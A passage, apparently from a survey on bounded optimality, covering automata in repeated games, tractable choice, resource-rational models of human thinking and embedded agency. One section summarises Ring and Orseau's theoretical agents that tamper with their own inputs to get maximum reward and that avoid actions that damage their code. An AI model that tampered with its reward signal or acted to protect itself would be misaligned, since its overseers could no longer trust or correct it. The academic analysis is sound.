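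Halpern and colleagues could not determine the best automaton of a given size, so theirs may not be bounded-optimal. But their five-state automaton earns less than 0.1 below the all-knowing agent, and no five-state automaton can earn more than that agent, so theirs is less than 0.1 below the best five-state automaton. They also prove that, with enough states and rare enough switches, their automaton's payoff gets arbitrarily close to the all-knowing agent's.

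### Cooperation between small automata

In all of these problems a larger machine can only help. That is no longer so when several agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 |
| Defect | 5 | −3 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect, each gets −3, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

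In a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. What they do in the second-to-last round cannot affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. People in experiments often cooperate anyway.

This argument requires a player who knows which round it is. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* uses automata whose action depends only on their current state and whose input is the other player's last action. *Tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

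Suppose the game has 100 rounds and one player uses tit for tat. If the other player defects before the last round, it gains 2 at once but then loses at least 6, because tit for tat defects in return. It can do better than cooperating throughout only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the 100th. An automaton that does this sees its opponent cooperate in every round, so it needs 100 states to count the rounds. With 99 or fewer, it would return to an earlier state and cooperate forever. If neither player can use more than 99 states, tit for tat is a best reply to itself, and both players cooperate throughout. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the limit makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

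Each player gets 3 per round in the cooperative equilibrium and −3 with no limit on machine size, so both would be better off if neither machine could count to 100.

Automata can cooperate even when they are large enough to count the rounds. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, long games have equilibria close to full cooperation if the size limit for at least one player grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis also proved similar results in 1994. Halpern and Pass explain that the players in these equilibria begin with random moves that each has to remember, which takes up so many states that too few are left for counting.

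Halpern and Pass doubt that people cooperate for this reason, because the strategies are complicated and need large automata. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that such a pattern breaks down under any noise, since one misread move ruins the sequence.

The argument from counting also depends heavily on the type of machine. An automaton needs a state for every round, but an ordinary program can count to 100 with seven bits of memory. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* reports Lacôte's result that, under limits on program length, players can sustain cooperation exactly when one player's program has to be much shorter than the number of rounds.

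### A price can help or hurt cooperation

Charging for states can destroy the cooperation that a limit makes possible. When two of Neyman's tit-for-tat automata play each other, neither ever enters its defecting state. If states cost anything, a player gains by replacing tit for tat with a one-state automaton that always cooperates. The other player can then gain by always defecting. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein studied players who want the highest payoff and prefer the smallest automaton that earns it. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2014) recounts that this preference rules out some payoffs that would otherwise be possible in equilibrium. In that paper, Hernández and Solan prove that all these payoffs become possible again if memory has a real cost and players can choose their automata at random.

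In Halpern and Pass's version, charging for memory has the opposite effect and can sustain cooperation. Their machines receive the other player's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory. Counting rounds does need memory, which reduces a player's payoff by α. A payoff in round m is multiplied by δᵐ, with δ between 0.5 and 1, so later payoffs count for less. In a game of N rounds, where N is more than 2, defecting in the last round gains 2δᴺ, so tit for tat is an equilibrium if α is at least 2δᴺ. With δ = 0.9, this gain is about 0.24 in a game of 20 rounds and 0.00005 in a game of 100, so in a long game even a tiny charge for memory is enough.

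The same strategy therefore has two states on one machine and one state on the other, and this difference determines whether a charge for memory undermines the strategy or protects it. Predictions based on charges for computation are only as reliable as the description of the machine.

Halpern and Pass themselves raise a more general objection, that one can "explain" any computable strategy by assuming that every alternative costs too much. They reply that people do stick with familiar strategies because switching takes effort, and that experiments can test particular costs. For example, if players cooperate because counting rounds is a burden, they should behave differently when a display shows how many rounds are left.

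### Programs that play against other programs

A bounded-optimal program exists for every finite machine and every fixed task environment. If the environment contains another agent, the best program depends on that agent's program. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a machine that always cooperates is to always defect, but a small automaton playing against tit for tat does best to cooperate. In a quiz show where the first contestant to press the buzzer answers, how long a contestant should think depends on how long the others think.

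The relative size of the machines can matter more than their absolute size. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Neyman's survey describes results for long games in which the first player has an automaton with n states. The second player needs roughly 2ⁿ states to gain a large advantage. With a number of states well above this threshold, the second automaton can identify the first one's strategy and win almost every round. If its size grows more slowly than exponentially with n, as n³ does, it gains almost nothing in the long run. This is because the first player can repeat a random sequence of n moves, and there are 2ⁿ such sequences, too many for the second automaton to prepare for.

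There may also be no pair of programs that are best replies to each other, even when each player has a best reply to every program. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose that using a program that randomizes lowers a player's payoff by a small amount ε compared with using one that does not.

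Whatever the other player does, a program that always plays the best fixed move against it does strictly better than any program that randomizes, because it avoids the charge of ε. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's. So the game has no equilibrium, however small ε is.

A game can lack an equilibrium even without an explicit charge for randomness. A program that tosses a fair coin at most k times can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, so it can't produce the 1/3 that the ordinary game's equilibrium requires. If the first 10,000 steps are free and later ones are not, no program can play that equilibrium exactly without risking a charge, and the game with charges has no equilibrium.

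This matters little in practice, because if both players choose each move with probability 1/3 and incur the charge, neither can gain more than ε by changing programs. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium always exists if the number of possible inputs is finite, a program can compute the game's probabilities and payoffs, and players can randomize without a charge among a finite set of deterministic machines.

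An agent does not need perfect randomness against an opponent with limited computing power. A tennis player whose choice between serving left and right isn't perfectly random loses nothing if finding the pattern would distract the receiver more than it would help. Cryptographers rely on the same idea when they replace truly random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom generator.

Here an agent's choice of machine also determines what the agent remembers, whereas in ordinary game theory the rules of the game do. Halpern and Pass (2018) point out in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* that an agent can rationally choose to forget if remembering carries a penalty.

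### Which choices can anyone make in a reasonable time?

A person with a laptop can compute far more than an automaton can. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, requires only that some program could make the decision-maker's choices in polynomial time. His decision-maker faces many decisions at once, like a shopper in a supermarket or an investor choosing among hundreds of shares.

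Even this weak limit rules out most utility functions. Suppose the decision-maker maximizes expected utility exactly and treats the decisions as interchangeable, as an investor does if a dollar from one share is as good as a dollar from another. Camara proves that if P and NP differ, her utility must be a sum of separate terms, one for each decision:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

She then makes each decision as if the others did not exist, which psychologists call narrow choice bracketing. If she cares only about her total income, she also has to be indifferent to risk.

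Bracketing can lose money. Suppose an investor values a total income of x dollars at √x. She can take $10 for certain or a bet that pays $25 if a fair coin lands heads. Her second choice is between another certain $10 and a bet that pays $25 if the same coin lands tails. Considered alone, each bet is worth 0.5 × √25 = 2.5, which is less than √10, or about 3.16. If she decides one at a time, she takes the $10 twice and ends up with $20, but the two bets together pay $25 for certain. The best combination is easy to find with two choices, but with n choices there are 2ⁿ combinations.

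Camara also considers decisions that aren't interchangeable. A shopper's needs for sunscreen and a winter coat both depend on where she lives, so she can plan her purchases for each possible home and then choose the home. He proves that exact maximization is still feasible if there are few enough such connections, and infeasible otherwise. The proof of infeasibility assumes a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted. A slightly weaker version may survive, as with the result on monotone circuits. The result for interchangeable decisions assumes only P ≠ NP, so it still stands.

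A decision-maker who cannot maximize exactly can approximate. For many goals, Camara proves that she cannot have all three of the following:

- choices that a program can make in polynomial time
- a guaranteed fraction of the best possible payoff
- choices that maximize the expected value of some utility function

This result assumes that NP problems remain hard even for programs given a limited amount of advice for each input size. Some fast methods guarantee at least half of the best payoff, but their choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Insisting on consistent preferences can therefore make a limited agent worse off by its own standards.

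In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers the objection that these results concern only the worst case. Suppose a method takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for something less than the best. Camara agrees that this is reasonable, but it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. In his view, the definition of rationality needs to change. Bounded optimality is one such change, since it would rate the one-minute method by its average score.

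A single decision can also be hard if the evidence is difficult to interpret. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows exactly how its evidence arises: it has a circuit that turns the true state and some random bits into a signal. For example, an investor may know how a company's accountants and auditors produce its annual report. The agent sees one signal and must choose an action. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time program can always choose the best action, unless one action is best in every state.

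Approximation hardly helps if the guarantee has to hold after every signal. Suppose two states are equally likely, and an agent gets 3 for guessing the state correctly and 1 for guessing wrong. An agent that ignores the signal always gets at least a third of the best payoff. Liu's theorem implies that no polynomial-time program can guarantee a larger fraction, even with only two possible signals.

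A guarantee about the average payoff is easier. The agent can simulate the circuit many times for each state, count how often each state produces the signal it saw, and choose accordingly. In this example, if there are 100 possible signals, about 17,000 simulations per state are enough to be 99% sure of a policy that earns at least 90% of the best average payoff. The number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of possible signals, so the method takes too long if the signal can be any 100-bit string. Under a stronger assumption, which several cryptosystems also need, no fast method works for all such circuits.

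Liu's theorems are about programs that must handle every circuit. For a single circuit with two possible signals, a two-entry table is enough, though the designer may find it hard to fill in.

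## Judging human thinking against the best strategy a brain can run

Psychologists often compare people with an ideal agent that follows logic, probability and expected utility. People fall short of this ideal in systematic ways, which psychologists call cognitive biases. For example, when people judge whether they are looking at a case of something, they often give too little weight to how common it is. A contributor to Edge suggests that such comparisons may use the wrong standard. A brain has limited time and memory, so one can instead compare people with the best strategy a brain could run.

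### From assumed limits to a prediction

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, apply Russell and Subramanian's definition to people. The machine is now a theory of the mind's processing limits, such as how long it takes to recognize a tone or move the eyes. An analysis has four steps:

1. State the machine's limits, the environment and the utility function.
2. Find the program with the highest expected utility among those the machine can run.
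3. Simulate that program to predict reaction times, errors and other behaviour.
4. Compare the predictions with what people do.

In step 2, the psychologist picks the program for its utility, not its fit to the data. People may have arrived at a good program through practice, instruction or evolution. The theory doesn't claim that they carry out step 2 in their heads.

One of their examples is an experiment in which people responded to a tone by speaking and to a visual pattern by pressing a key. They earned more money for responding faster, but lost points if they pressed the key before they spoke. Human timing varies at random, so people who aimed for a very short gap between the two responses risked making them in the wrong order.

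Suppose each millisecond of gap loses 0.1 points, the wrong order loses 100, and the actual gap varies around the intended gap g in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ milliseconds. The expected loss is then

0.1g + 100 × (probability that the actual gap is below 0)

If σ is 50, the best gap to aim for is 102 milliseconds, and the responses come in the wrong order about 2% of the time. If σ is 25, the best gap is 59 milliseconds. The theory therefore predicts that people with steadier timing will leave shorter gaps, and researchers can measure that steadiness separately.

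Lewis and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to compare two theories of the mind. In ACT-R, the mind can select only one response at a time, while in EPIC it can select several at once. They found the best programs for simplified versions of both. Across four experiments, the predictions explained between 77% and 89% of the variation in how long people took on the second of two tasks. ACT-R's predictions were closer to the data. But the best programs for both machines slowed down when doing both tasks together, so this slowing alone is not evidence that people can select only one response at a time.

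In another experiment, people looked at six strings of four letters and decided whether all of them were words. A program for this task consists of two thresholds: how sure the reader must be about a string before moving on, and how sure they must be about the whole list before answering. The best thresholds are higher when the rewards favour accuracy over speed, so people should look at each string for longer, and they did. Lewis and colleagues then removed the delays in controlling the eyes from the model and recomputed the best thresholds. The predictions became worse, even when the researchers set the visual noise in each version to the level that fit best. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a related approach to reading.

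People may also be adapted to an environment different from the laboratory. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right answer is A and 2, but many people choose A and 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice makes sense if people are used to rules about rare things. To find out whether a rare disease causes a rare symptom, examining people who have the symptom is more useful than searching for the disease among the many who don't. This explanation depends on the environment and doesn't require any limits on the mind.

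### Charging for thought

It is hard to calculate the value of a strategy over someone's whole life. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, usually considers one decision at a time and charges for the thinking. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define the best strategy h* for a brain B as

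h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, over all h in H_B

Here H_B is the set of strategies the brain can execute, u(result) is the utility of the decision's outcome, and the cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) used a game in which mouse clicks stand in for mental operations, which nobody can observe directly. Participants see a map of connected locations, each of which hides a gain or a loss. They can click on a location to reveal its value, but every click has a fee. When they have seen enough, they follow a path to one of the outermost locations and collect the values along the way. They can't click again once they start moving. A strategy's score is its expected reward minus its expected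 total click fees.

In a small version with two separate paths, each path has a near location worth 1 or −1 and a far one worth 10 or −10. All values are equally likely, and each click costs 1.

| Strategy | Expected reward | Clicks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a path without looking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check one near location | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Check one far location | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Check all four locations | 5.25 | 4 | 1.25 |

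The best strategy is to check one far location, take that path if the value is 10, and take the other path otherwise. The remaining clicks could raise the expected reward by only 0.25.

The running time of earlier methods for finding good strategies grew exponentially with the size of the map. Consul and colleagues sped up the search by considering only strategies that first choose a destination and then plan the route to it. When they taught people these strategies, people scored significantly higher on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead. None of the earlier methods had produced strategies that helped people with these problems.

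Skirzyński and colleagues turned strategies of this kind into flowcharts, which improved people's planning in three types of problem. In a further experiment, the flowcharts helped people more than training with performance feedback did.

These results are useful for teaching, but they also show that people do not automatically use the best strategy in an unfamiliar game. The untaught participants may have been saving mental effort, since the score includes only the fee for clicking, not the effort of deciding where to click. They may also have needed more practice. Lieder (2020) presents evidence that people in a new environment gradually learn to use their time and mental resources better.

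Experienced players of a familiar game seem to do better. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) uses a chess engine and a large set of online games to show that players think longer when thinking is worth more, and that the time they take also reflects the disadvantage of using up the clock. This is how players should behave according to Russell and Wefald's value of computation, although they could follow the pattern and still think for too long or too short a time overall.

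### The size of a program and the effort of running it

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) distinguish the number of bits needed to *implement* an algorithm from the time, memory or effort needed to *execute* it. In chess, for example, a program for full minimax search is short but would take too long to run, while a complete table of best moves would be fast to use but too large to store. Most resource-rational models limit only the resources needed to execute an algorithm. Limiting the number of bits is harder, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every task.

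Binz and colleagues suggest using neural networks to limit both. In meta-learning, training a network on many learning problems turns it into a learning algorithm. In their example, a biologist has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. The average lengths of species follow a bell curve around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The three insects average 14.3 cm, but probability theory gives a best prediction of 13.8 cm, because most species are smaller.

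A network can learn to make nearly the same prediction without being given this formula. During training, it receives a few lengths from one species, predicts the next, and repeats this for many other species. Training adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to inputs. The weights then stay fixed, so the network learns about a new species only through its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers can therefore limit storage by restricting the weights and limit the effort of running the network by restricting the activations.

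Both kinds of limit have produced human-like behaviour. In 2020 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues trained neural networks to reason about probabilities and varied the number of hidden units, which carry information between input and output. With only one hidden unit, the network sometimes neglected how common things were. It also showed conservatism, meaning that it revised its estimates less than the evidence warranted.

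Two years later, Marcel Binz and colleagues limited the number of bits needed to describe a network's weights. A network given information about which features of the options mattered most learned to decide by a single feature, while one given only whether each feature was good or bad learned to weight all features equally. Psychologists had already proposed both rules as descriptions of how people choose.

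The two limits overlap, because removing a hidden unit also removes its weights. Training may also fail to find the best network of a given size. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it will succeed, though in practice large enough networks often come close to the ideal predictions after such training.

### Remembering melodies

People also have to find the programs they store. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, study this with melodies. A learner could store the notes D, E, F, B, B, B, B one by one, or as a short program: go up two steps from D, then play B four times. Their model prefers programs with a low value of

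(number of wrong notes) + β × (length of the program)

where β is higher for learners with less memory. The model also limits how many candidate programs the learner can consider and how many earlier choices it can revise. For example, after hearing D, E, F, B, it may settle for "go up three steps from D", which gets the last note wrong. When more Bs follow, it can correct this only if it is able to go back far enough.

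The learner keeps programs it has used before in a library, which makes them shorter to refer to and easier to find, much like the stored solutions Solomonoff suggested for Levin search. Suppose a library program takes 3 bits to refer to but gets one note wrong, and a new program that gets every note right takes 10. If β is 0.1, the library program scores 1.3 and the new one 1.0, so the learner stores the melody exactly. If β is 1, the scores are 4 and 10, so the learner accepts the wrong note. The order in which people hear melodies should therefore affect how well they remember later ones.

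Zhou and colleagues recruited 100 people online and analysed the data from 96, after technical problems with the other four. Each participant learned five real melodies that used six different pitches. The experimenters divided every melody into six segments of about 15 notes. For each of the first five segments, participants copied the notes by following visual cues and then played the segment from memory. They never heard the sixth segment and had to make up a continuation. They received £4 plus a bonus for accuracy.

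On average, participants got 46% of the notes wrong when playing from memory. Random key presses would have got 83% wrong, and a baseline that predicted each note only from the one before it got 64% wrong. Errors that made a passage simpler were about five times as common as errors that repeated earlier material. This comparison is not conclusive, because a random mistake can also make a passage simpler. Participants' timing provides separate evidence, because they paused about every five notes and tended to slow down where the model predicted that one program would end and another begin.

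Zhou and colleagues compared their model, which has one library for the current melody and another for all melodies, with four simpler models. The two-library model fitted 53 of the 96 participants best. A model with a single library fitted 21 best, a model with fixed rules and no library fitted 17, and models that only repeated notes or memorized chunks fitted the other 5. In tests on simulated data, the two-library model had generated the data in 76% of the cases where it fitted best.

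The model also predicted the continuations better than its rivals, although the researchers had fitted it only to what participants played from memory. It was much worse at predicting which participants would do well. Its predicted error rates for the continuations had a correlation of 0.23 with participants' actual error rates, so it explained only about 5% of the variation between people. Participants who had more memory, according to the model, tended to have slightly smaller search budgets (a correlation of −0.24).

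The experiment did not systematically vary the order of the melodies, so it did not directly test whether early melodies shape what people learn later. Zhou and colleagues suggest this as a next step. They also leave out the effort of maintaining the libraries. The results support the idea that people compress melodies under limits on memory and search. They do not show that people use the best method their limits allow, because the model assumes one way of searching and nobody has shown that it is the best.

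### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

A theorist can call it optimal to think for ten minutes about which cereal to buy, by assuming that thinking is a small burden, or to grab the nearest box, by assuming that it is a large one. Halpern and Pass raised the same worry about their own model. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) accept that they don't test the assumption of optimality. When a prediction fails, they keep it and revise their theory of the mind's limits.

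That makes optimality unfalsifiable on its own, but researchers can still test it together with a specific theory of the limits, as in the comparison of ACT-R and EPIC. Lewis and colleagues add that a limit should count as part of an explanation only if a model without it fails, so they removed the delays from their eye-movement model.

A theorist can also estimate mental effort in one situation and use the estimate to predict behavior in another. In the small planning game, checking a far location raises the expected reward by 5 points, so a player should stop checking when the fee rises above 5. If a player stops at a fee of 4, the theorist could explain this by saying that a click takes mental effort worth 1 point. But if the far locations are then worth 20 or −20, the check is worth 10 points, so the same player should keep checking until the fee reaches 9. If she stops at 6, the explanation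 was wrong, unless the theorist can give a reason, other than fitting the new result, why the effort changed.

### Who finds the best strategy?

Choosing the best way to think can be harder than the original decision. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution has already found good methods for most of their decisions. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that this reply only moves the difficulty to evolution.

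Rich and colleagues define the evolution of a mind as a computational problem. The inputs are a list of situations, a set of possible actions, a measure of how good each action is in each situation, and a class of possible minds that need different amounts of resources to run. The task is to find a mind whose actions are good enough on average and whose resource use is below a given limit. Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by translating another NP-hard problem into it. In that other problem, the input is a list of possible teams of three, and the task is to decide whether some of the teams together include every person exactly once. They prove the same for two rival theories, one in which the mind uses a toolbox of simple rules and another in which it consists entirely of specialized modules.

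Evolution could easily find a classically rational mind, because a short program can search through every action and pick the best. But like full minimax search, that program would be too slow to help an animal survive.

Rich and colleagues argue that evolution's randomness and lack of a goal do not help, because random search cannot efficiently solve problems that are intractable for other methods. Adding cultural evolution does not change this. A better reply is that hard cases may be rare, as with the search for programs in general, and evolution needed to succeed only in the environments that existed. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way that makes its problems solvable. Until someone identifies what makes it friendly, saying that evolution found the best strategy does not explain how it could have done so.

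### Does a good fit show that people optimize?

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths present optimality as a research tool but sometimes seem to claim that people really are resource-rational. The tool can be useful even if that claim is false, because assuming that people use the best strategy narrows down the many mental processes that could have produced their behaviour. Experiments can then show where people depart from that strategy. But a good fit does not establish that the strategy is the best one available, since a slightly worse one might predict almost the same behaviour.

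To judge how well people do, we compare their scores with the best achievable score. In the small planning game, an ideal player who could see everything without a fee would earn 5.25 points on average. With a fee of 1, the best strategy averages 4 points, and a player who checks all four locations averages 1.25. That player falls 4 points short of the ideal. The fee makes 1.25 points of that loss unavoidable, and she could recover the other 2.75 with a better strategy. We can calculate this because the experimenter sets the fee and knows every strategy the game allows. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows all the strategies a brain can run or what resources each one uses, so the division between unavoidable and recoverable losses depends on the limits the researcher assumes.

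## When the machine is part of the environment

In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment responds only to the agent's actions. It can't damage the machine, read the program or detect how hard the processor is working. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which the processor's workload does matter. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can run a very long computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's processor gets too hot.

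A program that takes one prize scores 1, and a program that computes how to crack the box scores 0. But suppose the designer did this computation beforehand and stored the answer in the program. That program can crack the box without heating up, and it scores 10. Two programs that take the same action can therefore have different scores, which the original definitions rule out. To allow for this, the next state of the environment has to depend on the program l and the machine's internal state iₜ as well as the action:

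xₜ₊₁ = fₑ(aₜ, l, iₜ, xₜ)

A best program still exists, because a designer can score every program in L_M in this environment. But the designer can no longer choose among agent functions alone, because an agent function doesn't determine a score.

### Damage to the machine

Suppose a factory robot can run one of two programs. The fast program earns 1 point an hour, with a 1% chance each hour of wrecking the computer it runs on. The careful program earns 0.8 points an hour, with a 0.1% chance. If nothing could damage the computer, the fast program would always be better. Even with the risk, it is better over a ten-hour shift, averaging 9.6 points to the careful program's 8.0. But if the robot works until its computer breaks, the fast program earns 100 points on average and the careful one 800.

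"The best program for this machine" is still well defined, as long as the score covers what happens after the damage. If the environment can also rewrite the code, l is only the program the machine starts with.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider learning agents whose code the environment can change. One of them, the survival agent, gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is intact. In one environment, action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it would not find out if that action later became harmless.

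A reward-seeking agent can end up behaving the same way. If it can tamper with its own inputs so that it always receives the maximum reward, it has nothing left to gain and can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simple case, the optimal agent of this kind acts exactly like the optimal survival agent.

### Environments that read the program

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The predictor could be a program that reads the agent's code. If the predictor is right with probability p, a program that takes only the closed box earns 1,000,000p dollars on average, and a program that takes both earns 1,000,000(1 − p)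 + 1,000. Taking only the closed box is better whenever p is above 0.5005.

Many philosophers think the agent should nevertheless take both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. Bounded optimality ranks programs, and the designer's choice of program does affect what the predictor reads. But if the predictor filled the boxes before the designer wrote any code, basing its prediction on the designer's earlier work, the same dispute arises over which program the designer should write.

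*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a similar question, whether an agent should choose as if it controlled every robot that runs its code. In Halpern and Pass's prisoner's dilemma, a program that will run on both machines scores 3 if it cooperates and −3 if it defects. If the other machine keeps its present program whatever the designer does, defecting scores higher than cooperating. So the best program is well defined only if the task environment specifies what else changes when the program does.

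An environment that reads code can also penalize a program arbitrarily. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent 0 and every other agent 1. If the possible environments include one like this for every program, at every level of complexity, then every program's worst-case score is 0, and the worst-case definition of asymptotic bounded optimality doesn't distinguish between them.

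The average score can still distinguish between programs if the environment is more likely to punish some than others. The best program is then the one the environment is least likely to punish, and which program that is could depend on bits the machine never reads. If the machine can run N programs and the environment is equally likely to punish any one of them, they all score 1 − 1/N.

An agent that reads its own code can also go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

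If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. Löb's theorem says that whenever a formal system can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

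This is a problem for the agent, but not for the definition of the best program. A designer who compares programs from outside can see that this one scores 5, while a program that takes the larger bill scores 10.

### Rewriting the program and buying hardware

A program that rewrites itself fits the original definition as long as it stays on the same machine. Its internal state can hold code, so it is still a member of L_M. Orseau and Ring also read the definition this way.

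Suppose the mail sorter can buy a chip twice as fast, for a price equal to the value of 10,000 correctly sorted letters. With rule 1 at quality 0.3, the best program is worth 0.30 per letter on the old chip and 0.49 on the new one. If 100,000 letters remain, keeping the old chip yields 30,000, while immediately buying the new one yields 49,000 − 10,000 = 39,000. The best program for the old chip therefore buys the new chip and switches to rule 1 followed by rule 3. If only 50,000 letters remain, the sorter should keep the old chip, which yields 15,000 instead of 14,500.

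"The best program for this machine" now has to mean the best program to *start* on this machine. Such a program exists, but the old chip's feasible set doesn't limit what the agent can do later.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a further problem for an agent that, much like a Gödel machine, changes its own code only if it can prove that the change is safe. If the new version will also act on proofs, the agent has to show that whatever the new version proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove this about itself, so the agent can't approve even a new version that reasons exactly as it does.

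Simply letting the agent trust its own proofs leads to the opposite failure. Suppose it wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

One partial solution is for each version to use a weaker formal system than the version before, so an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Another partial solution allows unlimited rewrites, but only for statements of a restricted kind.

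### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring remove the separation between machine and environment in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. An outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. In the second stage, the environment runs the code too, so its laws determine how much computation the agent can do per step.

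Percepts and actions then disappear from the mathematics. When the agent perceives something, the environment has changed the agent's memory. When the agent acts, its code has affected the rest of the environment. All that remains is a sequence π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, where πₜ is everything the agent consists of at step t, both code and memory. The environment ρ gives the probability of each πₜ, given the earlier ones. The value of a history is

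V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜu(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. The utility u is between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1. The best starting program is

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most l bits

The limit l is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Without it, the best starting program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the starting program, π₁, so the agent can grow afterwards if the environment allows.

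Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. If l is 100, the designer can set a 10 by 10 square of cells. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy it.

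If the heart is a 2-by-2 block and nothing disturbs it, the designer can leave the rest of the square empty, because such a block never changes on its own. If gliders are common, the best square might have to detect and avoid them, provided 100 cells are enough to do so.

The best starting program is well defined because there are only 2¹⁰⁰ possible squares, but the phrase "for this machine" no longer has a clear meaning, since the l bits could describe a program, a processor or a wall against gliders. A designer therefore can't say how much of an agent's shortfall is due to the hardware and how much is due to the program.

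Orseau and Ring acknowledge that their framework also hides the loop of percepts and actions, which makes it harder to reason about what an agent does and may be a step backward for narrow tasks. They also note that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may vanish soon after the first step. πₜ is then only the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates, which could be all of it.

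They also admit that we know little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Soares objects that the definition requires the designer to supply ρ, and so explains little about how an agent could learn what kind of world it is in. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say the definition seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

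Kosoy's point that a limited agent can't simulate its true environment applies here too. Soares gives the example of a predictor that considers only environments that take at most t steps per turn. Simulating them all takes the predictor more than t steps, so it excludes any world that contains itself and assigns zero probability to its own existence. Unlimited computing power doesn't solve this problem, since according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains another AIXI.

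### An agent simulated by its environment

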